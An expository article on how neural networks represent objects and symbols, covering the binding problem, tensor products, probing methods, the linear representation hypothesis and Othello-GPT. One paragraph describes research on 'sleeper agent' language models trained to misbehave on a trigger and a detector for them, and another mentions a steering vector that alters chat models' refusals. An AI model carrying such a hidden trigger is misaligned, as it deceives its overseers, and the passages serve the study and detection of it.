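# Objects, symbols and concepts in neural network representations, and what they mean for interpretability

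## What would it mean for a neural network to represent objects and symbols?

An artificial neural network is a program built from many simple units joined by weighted connections. Each unit adds up the signals that reach it, applies a simple function to the total and passes the result on. Training adjusts the weights until the outputs suit a task, such as naming the contents of a photograph or predicting the next word of a text. For every input, each layer of units produces a list of numbers, called its activations, and that list is the layer's *representation* of the input. Programmers choose the task and how the units are connected, but not what the activations in the middle layers stand for.

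People describe the same inputs as separate objects with properties and relations. Someone looking at a kitchen table might report a blue mug to the left of a white plate. Interpretability, the study of what goes on inside trained networks, depends a good deal on how closely the network's numbers match this kind of description. If a layer represents the mug separately from the plate, and the mug's colour separately from its shape, a researcher can hope to explain the network's behaviour in ordinary words. Otherwise, the explanation will have to take some other form.

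A *feature* is a property of the input that a representation encodes. Smolensky (1990), in *Tensor Product Variable Binding and the Representation of Symbolic Structures*, illustrates two ways of encoding with NETtalk, an early network that learned to pronounce written English. NETtalk's output layer has one unit per phonetic feature. For the vowel in "we", the units for front, tensed and high-frequency are 1, and those for back, stop and nasal are 0. This code is *distributed*, because each sound is a pattern over many units and each unit helps encode many sounds. The input code is *local*, because each unit stands for one letter at one of seven positions. In larger networks, a feature often has no unit of its own and instead corresponds to a direction in the space of activations, which is a weighted combination of many units.

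In this literature, *object* has a broad meaning. Greff, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020), in *On the Binding Problem in Artificial Neural Networks*, use it for anything a system can treat as one self-contained unit and combine with others. This includes physical things, spoken words, remembered entities, categories and goals. They concede that what counts as an object depends on context and task, and that even a tree, a hole or a river is hard to define formally. A *symbol* is a token that stands for something and can be part of larger expressions without losing its identity. "Mary" is the same word in "John loves Mary" and "Mary loves John", though its role differs.

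### Present, separable, used

Someone who says that a network represents objects may be making any of three claims, and they differ a great deal in strength.

*Presence* means that an observer could compute the information from the activations. This is a weak condition, since the pixels of a photograph contain everything the photograph shows about the mug, but we wouldn't call a grid of pixels a representation of objects. *Separability* means that the information occupies its own part of the representation, such as a group of units or a few directions, which a researcher can read or change without changing the rest. *Use* means that the network's output depends on the information, so that deleting or editing it changes the output in the way we would expect from its meaning. Neither separability nor use implies the other, because a network may carry separable information that no later layer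 uses, and it may use information that is mixed with other information across a whole layer.

*Does Object Binding Naturally Emerge in Large Pretrained Vision Transformers?* (Li, Salehi and colleagues, 2025) offers evidence of all three kinds about a single piece of information. A vision transformer cuts an image into patches, computes a vector for each and lets the patches exchange information through a mechanism called attention. To test whether the vectors record which patches belong to the same object, Li and colleagues trained a probe, a small model that predicts a property from activations, on pairs of patches. It answered correctly for 90.2% of pairs on DINOv2-Large and 76.3% on another network, MAE. The MAE result is weak, because most pairs come from different objects and a probe that always answered "different" would score 72.6%. A probe that multiplied the two patch vectors together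 did much better than one that only added weighted features, so calling information "present" always means that some particular decoder can extract it.

For separability, they assumed that each patch vector is the sum of a part that describes the patch and a part that ties it to other patches, and they located the same-object signal in a small subspace. Deleting that signal lowered performance on downstream tasks and worked against the network's training objective, which is evidence that the network uses the signal.

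### The binding problem

A small example shows why information about objects is harder to hold than information about properties. Suppose a network sees scenes of two coloured shapes. Two units encode colour, with red = (1, 0) and blue = (0, 1). Two more encode shape, with circle = (1, 0) and square = (0, 1). With the colour numbers written first, a red circle is (1, 0, 1, 0) and a blue square is (0, 1, 0, 1). The obvious code for a scene that contains both is the sum:

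- red circle and blue square: (1, 0, 1, 0) + (0, 1, 0, 1) = (1, 1, 1, 1)
- blue circle and red square: (0, 1, 1, 0) + (1, 0, 0, 1) = (1, 1, 1, 1)

If a code records only that red, blue, a circle and a square are present, a red circle and a blue square get the same code as a blue circle and a red square. No decoder, however powerful, can recover which colour goes with which shape. Recording which features belong to the same object is called *binding*, and the difficulty of doing it in a code made of shared features is the *binding problem*. Greff and colleagues illustrate it with a red apple and a green pear, and they credit Frank Rosenblatt with pointing out a simple form of it in neural networks in 1961. They call the failure the superposition catastrophe, a term from the neuroscientist Christoph von der Malsburg. ("Superposition" here means adding patterns together. In recent interpretability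 work, the same word refers to a layer encoding more features than it has dimensions.) The problem also arises in brains. Li and colleagues cite Balint's syndrome, in which patients still perceive features but fail to bind them.

Language raises the same difficulty. *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (Fodor and Pylyshyn, 1988) describes a network that encodes the belief that John loves Mary as a set of active features: John-as-agent, loves, Mary-as-patient. If the network also encodes the belief that Bill hates Sally, the combined set fits equally well with John loving Sally and Bill hating Mary, because no feature specifies whether Mary is loved or hated.

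One fix is to add a unit for each combination, such as red-circle, red-square or agent-of-loving-Mary. Fodor and Pylyshyn object that the number of units would have to grow roughly as fast as the number of sentences in the language. They cite the psychologist George Miller's estimate that there are about as many well-formed twenty-word English sentences as seconds in the history of the universe. A second problem matters more for generalisation. If John-as-agent and John-as-patient are separate primitive units, they share nothing except the word "John" in the labels a researcher gave them, so what a network learns about one does not carry over to the other.

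### Tensor products: binding by multiplication

Smolensky's solution builds the combination units by a rule. The outer product of two vectors multiplies every element of one by every element of the other and sets out the results in a grid. (*Tensor product* is the general name, which also covers products of three or more vectors.) For red and circle the grid has a single 1, in the red row and the circle column. Adding the grids of the two objects in each scene gives:

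| | Red circle, blue square: circle | Red circle, blue square: square | Blue circle, red square: circle | Blue circle, red square: square |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **red** | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| **blue** | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The code for the scene with the red circle is the identity matrix, which has ones on the main diagonal, and the code for the scene with the blue circle has ones on the other diagonal. The codes now differ, and we can use them to find the circle's colour. Multiplying the matrix by the circle vector (1, 0) picks out the circle column, which is (1, 0), or red, in the first scene and (0, 1), or blue, in the second.

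In Smolensky's general scheme a structure consists of *roles* and the *fillers* that occupy them. The string "aba" has three roles (first, second and third position) filled by a, b and a. Each filler is a vector f, each role is a vector r, and the code for the whole structure is the sum of the products:

s = f₁ ⊗ r₁ + f₂ ⊗ r₂ + f₃ ⊗ r₃

*Unbinding* recovers a filler from that sum. Smolensky proves that recovery is exact if each role has only one filler and the role vectors are linearly independent, meaning none is a weighted sum of the others. Each role i then has an unbinding vector uᵢ whose inner product is 1 with rᵢ and 0 with every other role vector. Multiplying s by uᵢ removes the other roles' terms and leaves fᵢ.

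A network can also skip computing unbinding vectors and query with the role vector itself. If the role vectors are orthogonal, the answer contains only the right filler. Otherwise it also contains other fillers, each in proportion to the overlap between its role and the queried one. For example, if two role vectors have equal length and are 60 degrees apart, the answer contains the right filler plus half of the wrong one. The same interference occurs when a structure has more roles than a fixed network has linearly independent role vectors. The network can still accept the extra roles, but the interference between fillers grows gradually as they are added.

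A binding needs as many units as the filler dimension times the role dimension, so fillers of 100 numbers and roles of 10 take 1,000 units. Nesting multiplies the number of units again, because a nested role, such as "left branch of the right branch" in a binary tree, is itself a product of two role vectors. Even with roles of only two numbers each, a filler of 100 numbers ten levels down needs 100 × 2¹⁰, or about 100,000, units. This is still far fewer than one unit per sentence would require, because the count depends on the length of the vectors and not on how many things they can stand for, and a pattern over 100 units can stand for vastly more than 100 fillers. The colour-shape example doesn't show this advantage because its codes are local, which makes its four binding units the same as the four combination units red-circle, red-square, blue-circle and blue-square.

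The choice of roles also matters. The example uses shapes as roles, which fails for a red circle beside a blue circle. The circle role then has two fillers, so its column is (1, 1) and the theorem no longer applies. Smolensky describes the same problem with strings. If a network uses positions as roles and adds the code for "ab" to the code for "cd", the result is identical to the sum for "ad" and "cb". The binding problem has returned, because the sum doesn't show which letters belong to the same string. Greff and colleagues suggest roles that mark only which object a description belongs to, with the object's whole description as the filler. If each such role has a single unit of its own, the tensor product reduces to a row of separate vectors, one per object, which are the *slots* of later object-centric networks.

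### The dispute over connectionism

Smolensky began this work in response to Fodor and Pylyshyn's criticism of *connectionism*, the programme of explaining the mind by networks of simple units. In the 1980s connectionism was winning supporters from the older view that thinking is the manipulation of symbols. Fodor and Pylyshyn defended the older view, which they called Classical, and defined it by two commitments. The first is that mental representations have parts, and the meaning of the whole depends on the meanings of the parts and how they are arranged. The second is that mental processes respond to that structure, so a single operation can take any representation of the form "P and Q" and produce P.

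Fodor and Pylyshyn compare two machines that infer A from "A and B". The Classical machine writes expressions on a tape, and the expression "A and B" contains the expression "A" as a part. The connectionist machine has a node labelled "A and B" whose activity excites a node labelled "A", but neither node is part of the other. Changing the symbols on the tape changes what the Classical machine does, whereas swapping the node labels has no effect on how the network runs. Fodor and Pylyshyn therefore require a Classical system to use the structure of its expressions, in the sense of "use" given above. They state explicitly that a system with symbolic expressions does not count as Classical if its operation ignores their structure.

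Fodor and Pylyshyn's main argument is from *systematicity*. Any English speaker who can say that John loves the girl can also say that the girl loves John, whereas someone who had only memorised a phrase book might be able to say one and not the other. They extend the point to thought, including in animals without language. For example, they doubt that we will find an animal that can learn to pick the picture with the square larger than the triangle but cannot learn the reverse. This pattern is expected if the two thoughts consist of the same parts in different arrangements, but it would be a coincidence if each thought were an unstructured node. Fodor and Pylyshyn do not deny that a network could run a symbol system, since a network can implement a general-purpose computer. But they claim that connectionism would then describe only the implementation, and the theory of the mind would remain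 Classical. *Systematicity redux* condenses this into a dilemma: a connectionist theory that cannot explain systematicity is inadequate, and one that explains it by implementing a language of thought is not an alternative to the Classical theory.

Smolensky agreed that networks need something like constituents and held that tensor products supply them. But he thought that a network which merely implemented a symbol system would be as brittle as a conventional one, though faster and more tolerant of hardware faults. He considered it useful to describe a sentence symbolically, as a tree, but held that the network should process the tree's vector in the ordinary way, by applying many soft constraints at once. In his view, rules over discrete symbols only approximate this processing.

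Smolensky's tensor product construction answered one of the 1988 charges, that nobody had indicated how to get the force of structured symbols in a connectionist architecture. But Fodor (1997), in *Connectionism and the Problem of Systematicity (Continued)*, rejected the claim that vectors which encode Classical trees explain how concepts combine. The difficulty, by the standard of the 1988 paper, is that the filler in a summed tensor product is not present as a separate token, as "A" is on the tape. Any process that applies the right unbinding vector can recover the filler, but Smolensky's theorem guarantees only that such a vector exists, not that a given network applies it. The theorem also doesn't predict which codes a network will learn, and Smolensky judged the learning methods of his day too weak to acquire representations of language unaided.

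The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus argued for *variables*, placeholders that keep their role whatever fills them. In sequences that follow the rule ABA, such as "lamp, river, lamp", the third word repeats the first. Someone who has learned the rule can complete "cloud, fork" with "cloud" without ever having seen the two words together, so they can't be relying on associations between those particular words. As Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025) recount in *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Marcus and co-workers used tasks of this kind in 1999 to argue for symbol processing in human cognition, and Marcus (2001) is among those who hold that the machinery for it has to be innate. Variables could be necessary without being innate, and the variable-like codes that Yang and colleagues report in a trained language model support the need for variables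 but count against the need for innate machinery, at least for machines.

Greff and colleagues revisited the subject in 2020, when networks were far larger than those of the 1980s. They agree with the Classical camp about what is wrong with ordinary networks, but with the connectionists about how to fix it. Ordinary networks fail to generalise as people do, they argue, because the weights learned in training fix how information flows, so the network cannot regroup information to suit a new situation. Their examples include image classifiers that rely on texture more than shape, and agents trained on the video game Breakout that fail when the paddle shifts slightly. They would build in constraints under which symbol-like behaviour emerges from learning, rather than attach a symbolic reasoner to the network. They note that the network only has to behave as a symbol manipulator and does not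 need explicit symbols inside.

Their evidence consists mostly of behavioural failures. A lack of binding could explain these failures, but a network that binds correctly could also fail in the same ways for other reasons. They also inferred that symbolic processing does not arise simply as a by-product of learning. That is an empirical claim about the networks of the time, and the results of Li and colleagues on vision transformers are evidence against the claim that it holds for neural networks in general.

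### Dividing objects, dividing properties

Greff and colleagues want representations to have two kinds of structure that are easily confused. The first is separation between objects, so that their features do not interfere when the network represents several objects at once. The second is *disentanglement*, which means that each independent property of an object, such as colour or size, has its own place in the description of that object.

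A network can separate properties without separating objects. In the binding example, two units represent colour and two represent shape, but the network gives the same code, (1, 1, 1, 1), to a red circle and a blue square as to a blue circle and a red square. The opposite is also possible. Suppose each object has its own slot, and each slot has one unit for each combination of colour and shape: red circle, red square, blue circle and blue square. The network then keeps the objects separate, but it has no unit for red in general and no code for a green circle.

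Neither division produces the other. Grouping determines which numbers together describe one thing, but not how the thing's properties are divided among those numbers. Greff and colleagues add that the grouping should not depend on what an object looks like. They borrow an example from Marcus, the fairy-tale prince who becomes a frog and remains the same individual even though every visible property changes. Different objects must also be represented in a common format, so that a system can compare shape while ignoring colour and detect that a blue object has the same shape as a green one.

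The difference matters when a researcher tries to edit a representation, for example to change the circle in a scene from red to blue. This is impossible with (1, 1, 1, 1), because no number belongs to the circle rather than the square. With a slot of combination units, the researcher can switch off "red circle" and switch on "blue circle", but the same colour change for a square requires two other units. To pick out the circle and apply one change that means "blue" for any shape, the researcher needs a representation that separates both the objects from each other and colour from shape.

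## How do researchers find out what a representation contains?

Researchers usually start with a probe, which they train on a network's activations while leaving the network itself unchanged. A *linear probe* computes

ŷ = g(Wh + b)

Here h is the vector of activations at one layer, and W and b are the probe's weights, which training adjusts to fit labelled examples. The function g turns the result into a prediction. It leaves the result unchanged when the probe predicts a number, such as an object's position, and converts scores into probabilities when the probe predicts a category. A *non-linear probe* has one or more hidden layers of its own between h and the prediction.

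Take a layer of two units and images of a single coloured shape. Suppose the network adds (1, 1) to the activations for red and (−1, −1) for blue, and (2, −2) for a circle and (−2, 2) for a square:

| Object | Activations | Sum of the units | First unit minus second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red circle | (3, −1) | 2 | 4 |
| Red square | (−1, 3) | 2 | −4 |
| Blue circle | (1, −3) | −2 | 4 |
| Blue square | (−3, 1) | −2 | −4 |

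Neither unit gives the colour on its own. The first, for example, is 3 or −1 for red objects and 1 or −3 for blue ones. But a linear probe with weights (1, 1) gives a positive score for red and a negative one for blue. A probe with weights (1, −1) gives the shape.

Probing flourished between 2016 and 2019, according to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of interpretability. Researchers catalogued which syntactic categories, semantic roles and sentence lengths they could extract from the language networks of the time. Their findings describe networks that newer ones have replaced, but the arguments about what a probe score proves still apply.

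### What a score is worth

A high score establishes presence, the weakest of the three claims set out earlier. Whether the score is surprising depends on how well one could predict the property without the network. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, a preprint by an independent researcher, measures each score against a *floor*, which is the best score obtainable from some simple description of the input, and a *ceiling*, which is the best obtainable from the full input. The useful figure is the share of the gap that the probe recovers:

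(probe score − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

Garg applied this to several well-known results on language models, with the ceiling set to 1. One was a 2024 finding that linear probes could read the coordinates of named places from the activations of Llama-2. The scores are R² values, where 1 means perfect prediction and 0 means no better than always guessing the average. For places around the world, predicting coordinates from counts of short letter sequences in the names alone gives a floor of 0.61, but the published probes recover 63–77% of the gap between that floor and the ceiling. For places within New York City, the floor is 0.33 and the published scores are 0.22 for a smaller model and 0.36 for a larger one, so borough names and street numbers could account for all of the probes' success there.

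Testing a probe on material unlike its training data can lower the baseline accuracy it has to beat. Probes can tell true statements from false ones in Llama-2-era models, but a classifier that sees only the wording is 97–99% accurate on statements that one number is larger than another. When both are trained on number comparisons and tested on Spanish–English translations, the wording classifier's accuracy falls to 49%, which is chance, while the published probes reach 97%.

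A low score is harder to interpret, because the property may be absent or the activations may encode it in a form that this kind of probe cannot detect.

### When the probe does the work

A more powerful probe can separate groups that a linear probe cannot, but it may do so by computing something the network does not encode. Suppose we call red circles and blue squares "matched" and the other two objects "unmatched". No linear probe can separate the two groups, because the two matched points, (3, −1) and (−3, 1), have the same midpoint as the two unmatched ones. A non-linear probe can square each unit and subtract the second square from the first, which gives 8 for matched objects and −8 for unmatched ones. It would be right every time, even though the network encodes only colour and shape and the probe itself computes whether they match.

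John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed *control tasks* in 2019 to detect when a probe has learned a task itself instead of reading the answer from the representation. The researcher trains the same kind of probe on random labels, for instance one arbitrary label per word, which the probe can only predict by memorizing them. *Selectivity* is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task. If a large probe scores 97% on parts of speech and 90% on random labels, its selectivity is 7 points. A smaller probe that scores 95% and 60% has a selectivity of 35 points, so it is better evidence that the representation encodes parts of speech, despite its lower accuracy.

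*Minimum description length* probing, which Elena Voita and Ivan Titov introduced in 2020, takes into account a probe's complexity as well as its accuracy. It treats probing as the task of sending the correct labels to someone who already has the activations. The sender can transmit a probe plus corrections for its mistakes, and a shorter total message means the labels are easier to extract from the activations. A property that needs a complex probe takes a longer message than one that a simple probe can read, even if both probes are equally accurate.

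Barez and colleagues also recommend running the same probe on random representations as a baseline. They warn that, with a flexible enough mapping, researchers have matched even randomly initialised networks to whatever causal model they chose. The same worry applies to language models that answer questions about another model's activations, since they may reconstruct the original input and reason from that. *Probing the Latent World* (Liu, 2026) avoids both labels and language by sorting a video network's activations into eight symbols. Eight symbols can carry up to three bits of information, but these carried only 1.2–3.9% of that amount about the type of action.

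### Information that the network does not use

Control tasks and description lengths concern presence. To test use, researchers change the activations and observe the output.

*Erasure* removes what a probe can read. If w is the probe's direction, the edited activations are

h̃ = h − (h·w / ‖w‖²) w

Removing the direction w = (1, 1) turns both the red circle (3, −1) and the blue circle (1, −3) into (2, −2), so later layers can no longer tell them apart. In *amnesic probing*, which Yanai Elazar and colleagues introduced in 2021, researchers fit a linear probe, remove its direction and repeat until linear probes fail. They then measure how much worse the network performs. Li and colleagues used the same logic when they deleted the same-object signal from a vision transformer. A large drop in performance suggests that the network relied on the information, but it can mislead if the erasure also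 damaged other features. Unchanged performance is only weak evidence that the network didn't rely on the information, because it may hold a second copy elsewhere.

*Activation patching* replaces part of a network's activations on one input with the corresponding part from another. The researcher runs the network on a red circle and stores the component of its activations along (1, 1), then runs it on a blue circle and substitutes the stored component. The activations change from (1, −3) to (3, −1). If the network now answers "red", the substituted component is enough to change the answer. The result depends on which layer and position the researcher patches.

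*Steering* adds a fixed vector to a network's activations. The vector is often the difference between the average activations for two groups of inputs. The average is (1, 1) for red objects and (−1, −1) for blue ones, so the steering vector from blue to red is (2, 2), and adding it to the activations for any blue object produces those for the corresponding red one. In 2024, Andy Arditi and colleagues built such a vector from requests that chat models refuse and requests that they answer, and could use it to strongly alter how often the models refused. But Barez and colleagues point out that a steering vector may change several features at once or produce the expected behaviour through an unintended route. Successful steering therefore shows that the direction influences the output, but not how the network normally produces that output.

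For some purposes, it doesn't matter whether the model uses a representation. Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues (2024) studied "sleeper agents", language models trained to misbehave when a trigger appears. They built a detector from the difference in activations between a "yes" and a "no" answer to questions such as "Are you doing something dangerous?" Its AUROC, the probability that a random triggered input scores higher than a random normal one, was above 99%. They explained that triggered and normal inputs lie so far apart that many directions would separate them. If so, the detector still works, but its accuracy doesn't show that the model uses a representation of danger.

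### The linear representation hypothesis

All three interventions, as described, assume that a property has a direction. The *linear representation hypothesis* is the general claim that neural networks represent features of their input as directions in activation space. Nelson Elhage and colleagues popularised that wording in 2022. In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) counted five papers that had used the term by the end of 2022 and 612 by December 2025, and found that its meaning often differed between papers.

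The strong version of the linear representation hypothesis says that networks represent all their features linearly, and counterexamples have refuted it. Language models place the days of the week around a circle, and some recurrent networks encode a word's position in the size of a vector, so that positions form concentric layers. The weak version says that networks represent some features linearly, which is true but almost impossible to refute.

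Kiho Park and colleagues gave a more exact version in 2024, for concepts with two values, such as male and female. Take pairs of inputs x and x′ that differ only in the concept, and write h(x) for the activations. The concept has a linear representation if:

- the difference h(x′) − h(x) lies along the same direction v for every pair;
- a linear probe can measure the concept;
- adding a multiple of v to the activations changes the concept in the network's output.

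Colour in the two-unit example meets the first two conditions, because changing blue to red adds (2, 2) whatever the shape. Whether it meets the third depends on the layers that follow. Park and colleagues proved that the three conditions coincide with a suitable measure of angle. But Lee and colleagues note that the proof covers only a network's last layer, while most researchers apply the hypothesis to middle layers.

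The evidence also varies with the concept and the test. In one version of Llama-2, Park and colleagues found directions for gender and for the relation between a country and its capital, but not for the relation between a part and its whole. An older set of word vectors, GloVe, solved 75% of analogies such as "man is to woman as king is to queen" on one test and under 30% on a larger one. Lee and colleagues conclude that a claim of linear representation is well defined only for a stated model, layer, feature and dataset. (Why training should produce linear structure at all is a separate question, taken up later.)

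### Is a linear probe evidence of a linear representation?

A successful linear probe meets the second of Park's conditions. Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026) argue in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* that it doesn't show that the property is one of the main axes along which the network organises its inputs, although many researchers infer that it does.

Their argument starts from a network with random weights. Each of its units computes some arbitrary curved function of the input. With enough such functions, a weighted sum can approximate almost any smooth quantity, including properties that nobody trained the network to represent. More exactly, if d random units satisfy

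d ≥ kK²R² / (εδ)

then with probability at least 1 − δ some linear readout recovers k properties with a mean squared error of at most ε. K limits how large a unit's output can be, and R measures how complicated the properties are relative to the random functions. In a simulation with two hidden variables, about 100 random units were enough for nearly perfect decoding.

Kutluozen and colleagues contrast this with what they call a *linear world model*, in which most of the variation in the activations is a linear function of the chosen factors. They propose three tests to tell the two apart.

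*Reverse predictivity* reverses the probe by predicting the activations from the factors, and reports the share of the activations' variance that the prediction explains. In the two-unit example, a forward probe recovers colour perfectly, but the activations have a total variance of 10, of which colour accounts for 2 and shape for 8, so the reverse R² for colour is 0.2. Since r independent factors can explain no more variance than the r most variable directions contain, the researchers also divide the score by that ceiling. For a single factor in this example, the ceiling is 0.8, so colour's adjusted score is 0.25.

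*Spectral concentration* measures how much of the variance in those r most variable directions is linear in the factors, after the directions are rescaled to equal variance. It is zero for colour alone because the most variable direction encodes shape. To test *transfer*, researchers train a probe under one condition and test it under another to see whether the same direction still works.

The simulation shows that forward probing can miss large differences. Two trained networks both had a forward R² of 1.000, but reverse R² was 0.99 for the one trained with a penalty on large weights and 0.78 for the other. For random networks, reverse R² levelled off near 0.2.

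To test pretrained vision networks, Kutluozen and colleagues drew 20,000 cartoon scenes, each with four people and two animals, half in an underwater style and half in a western style. They probed the networks for the figures' 12 position coordinates. The six transformers in the table were trained on images alone (DINOv2 and three sizes of DINOv3), images with category labels (DeiT) or images with captions (CLIP). Each cell gives the result for the pretrained network first and for an untrained copy second.

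| Network | Forward R² | Reverse R² | Share of ceiling | Spectral concentration | Correlation across styles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv3 small | 0.86 / 0.45 | 0.257 / 0.023 | 0.38 / 0.04 | 0.27 / 0.03 | 0.47 / 0.09 |
| DINOv3 base | 0.91 / 0.66 | 0.188 / 0.023 | 0.31 / 0.04 | 0.26 / 0.03 | 0.46 / 0.10 |
| DINOv3 large | 0.91 / 0.74 | 0.169 / 0.024 | 0.26 / 0.05 | 0.24 / 0.02 | 0.48 / 0.06 |
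| DINOv2 | 0.91 / 0.58 | 0.224 / 0.028 | 0.35 / 0.05 | 0.26 / 0.04 | 0.34 / 0.07 |
| DeiT | 0.89 / 0.55 | 0.186 / 0.020 | 0.27 / 0.04 | 0.23 / 0.02 | 0.26 / 0.02 |
| CLIP | 0.87 / 0.45 | 0.174 / 0.020 | 0.27 / 0.04 | 0.21 / 0.02 | 0.34 / 0.31 |

Training clearly adds structure, and the reverse scores show this better than the forward scores. But the positions account for only about a quarter to two fifths of the variance that they could. Probes also lose much of their accuracy when the style changes, and probes on an untrained copy of CLIP transfer almost as well as probes on the trained network. On photographs of celebrities with 40 labelled attributes, the pretrained networks reached 28–36% of the ceiling and the untrained ones reached 7–11%.

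The reverse score also has a weakness, because a network can score highly without having learned anything. On dSprites, a set of plain images that each show one shape, untrained DINOv3 had a reverse R² of 0.61 and the pretrained network only 0.09, although the pretrained network was much better at forward decoding. Position and size account for much of the pixel variation in such simple images, so a random network that stays close to its input can get a high score.

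Low reverse scores don't refute the linear representation hypothesis either. Colour in the two-unit example has a perfectly consistent direction and still scores 0.2. A general-purpose network represents far more than 12 coordinates, and Kutluozen and colleagues say we should probably not expect a linear world model from one. The transfer results matter more for editing a representation, which requires a direction that keeps its meaning when the surroundings change. The researchers predict that directions that fail their tests will steer a network properly on familiar inputs and less well on unfamiliar ones, but they have not tested this.

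Conversely, a linear probe can fail even when a representation is linear in its features. This happens under *superposition*, where a layer encodes more features than it has dimensions. Suppose a two-unit layer encodes feature A as (2, 0), B as (0, 2) and C as (1, 1), and only one feature is active at a time. Each feature has its own direction, and a decoder that assumes only one is active can identify all three. But C lies halfway between A and B, so any linear probe gives it the average of their scores, and no threshold can separate C from both. Methods that exploit the rarity of active features, such as sparse autoencoders, are meant for this situation.

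Scenes with several objects are also harder to probe. When Kutluozen and colleagues showed DINOv3 one cartoon face, linear probes recovered the face's geometry almost perfectly. With two faces placed anywhere on the canvas, R² stayed below about 0.45 for every property. The network may have failed to bind the properties to the faces, or it may have bound them in a non-linear form. The success of Li and colleagues' multiplying probe suggests that non-linear binding is possible.

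### Comparing patterns of similarity

A probe finds only the properties that a researcher thinks to label. *Representational similarity analysis*, a method from neuroscience, compares two systems without labeled properties. The researcher presents the same inputs to both systems, measures how different each system's responses are to the two inputs in every pair, and correlates the two sets of differences. The systems can be two networks, a network and a brain, or a network and people's ratings of how similar things are. Their units need not correspond or even be equal in number, because the method compares only these differences.

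In the two-unit example, the distance between two objects is about 2.8 if they differ only in colour, 5.7 if they differ only in shape and 6.3 if they differ in both. In a system that responds only to shape, the distance is 0 for objects of the same shape and 1 for objects of different shapes. Over the six pairs of objects, the correlation between these two sets of distances is 0.98. For a system that responds only to colour, the correlation with the two-unit distances is −0.34, even though a linear probe reads colour from the two units without error. The method, like reverse predictivity, therefore measures what dominates a representation and can miss a property that accounts for little of the variance.

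Comparing distances between activations also doesn't show whether a network represents different properties separately. Rotating all the activations leaves every distance unchanged, so a network with one unit for colour and one for shape can give the same result as a network that mixes them. Barez and colleagues describe how researchers have used related measures, such as canonical correlation and centred kernel alignment, to test whether networks trained from different random starting points learn the same representation, apart from differences such as rotation.

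### Othello-GPT: from reading a board to editing it

Othello-GPT is a useful test of these methods because researchers know what the network ought to represent. In Othello, players take turns placing discs on an 8 × 8 board. Each new disc must trap a line of the opponent's discs, which then change colour. One move can alter many squares, so a list of moves doesn't directly show the current board.

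In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Kenneth Li and co-workers trained a small transformer to predict the next move in the board game Othello from the preceding moves alone. They wanted to know whether such a network memorises correlations between moves ("surface statistics") or builds a model of the process behind them. The network has eight layers and about 25 million weights, and it learned from 20 million games of random legal moves.

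Non-linear probes could recover the board from the network's activations. The researchers then edited the activations so that the decoded board showed a changed disc, and the network predicted moves that were legal on the altered board. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) raises the objection that the probe, rather than the network, may have computed the board. The edits partly answer this objection, since changing information that the network ignored should not have produced the right new moves.

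Nanda and Lee (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found a simpler, linear code for whether each disc belongs to the player about to move. Researchers had first looked for a disc's colour, and linear probes trained to classify discs as black or white had reached only 62–75% accuracy. Probes trained to classify them as "mine" or "yours", relative to the player about to move, reached 99%. Colour is harder for a linear probe to read for the same reason as the matched objects above. A disc is black if it is mine and black is to move, or if it is yours and white is to move, and no weighted sum of "mine" and "black to move" can express that either-or. Nanda and Lee could also change the network's predicted moves by adding vectors along the probe's directions.

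Garg's floor is the 80% of squares that someone would get right by recording which player placed each disc and ignoring every later change of colour. The linear black-or-white probe scores 74%, below this floor. A non-linear probe recovers 45% of the gap between the floor and a perfect score, and the linear mine-or-yours probe recovers 92%. The original non-linear scores were therefore weaker evidence than they looked, but the later linear scores are strong evidence. *MetaOthello* (2026) reports that the mine-or-yours code also appears in networks trained on several variants of the game at once, though probes read it less accurately there.

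Later work has disputed how much of a "world model" this amounts to. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) describes the network as first updating its internal board and then using it to find legal moves. *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics* (2024) examined the first step and found, among other things, a neuron that responds to one kind of capture and flips the trapped discs on the internal board. This fits a collection of local rules better than one general procedure, although local rules can still keep the board accurate.

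The network's play is good but not perfect. Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026), in *From States to Dynamics*, found that the probability it gives to illegal moves rises through the game, to 7.1% at move 58. They also describe a more serious problem, which Keyon Vafa and colleagues found in a version of Othello-GPT trained on real championship games. Unlike the version trained on random games, it may rate a move as legal after one opening and rate it as illegal after another that leads to an identical board. When Vafa and colleagues replaced even a small fraction of its moves with other legal ones, most of the resulting games became invalid. Yet a network of this kind can score almost perfectly on predicting legal moves and on board probes, so a probe that finds an accurate board in ordinary games does not show that the network treats identical boards alike.

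## Can a network be built to represent a scene object by object?

Greff and colleagues suggest giving each object its own vector. But an image reaches the network as a grid of patches, with nothing to mark which patches belong together, how many objects there are, or which vector should describe which object. *Object-centric* networks work this out anew for each image. Their object vectors, called slots, are interchangeable, so any slot can describe any object.

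*Object-Centric Learning with Slot Attention* (Locatello, Weissenborn and colleagues, 2020) introduced the most widely used way of filling the slots. The method resembles a transformer's attention mechanism, with one change that makes the slots compete.

### Slot Attention step by step

An encoder first computes a vector xⱼ for each patch, which includes the patch's position. The K slots start as random draws from a single distribution, whose mean and spread the network learns. Since every slot starts from the same distribution and goes through the same operations, no slot specialises in cars or in the left half of the picture, and a user can change the number of slots after training. The network then repeats four steps, usually three times:

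1. Learned linear maps turn each patch into a *key* kⱼ and a *value* vⱼ, and each slot into a *query* qᵢ. The key determines which slots the patch matches, and the value is what a slot receives from it.
2. The network scores each match by the inner product of query and key, and converts the scores into shares with a softmax over the slots: aᵢⱼ = exp(qᵢ·kⱼ / √D) / Σₘ exp(qₘ·kⱼ / √D). D is the length of the queries and keys. For each patch, the shares of all the slots add up to 1.
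3. Each slot's update is the weighted mean of the values: uᵢ = Σⱼ aᵢⱼvⱼ / Σⱼ aᵢⱼ.
4. A gated recurrent unit, a small network that learns how much of an old state to keep, combines uᵢ with the old slot. A further small network can then refine the result.

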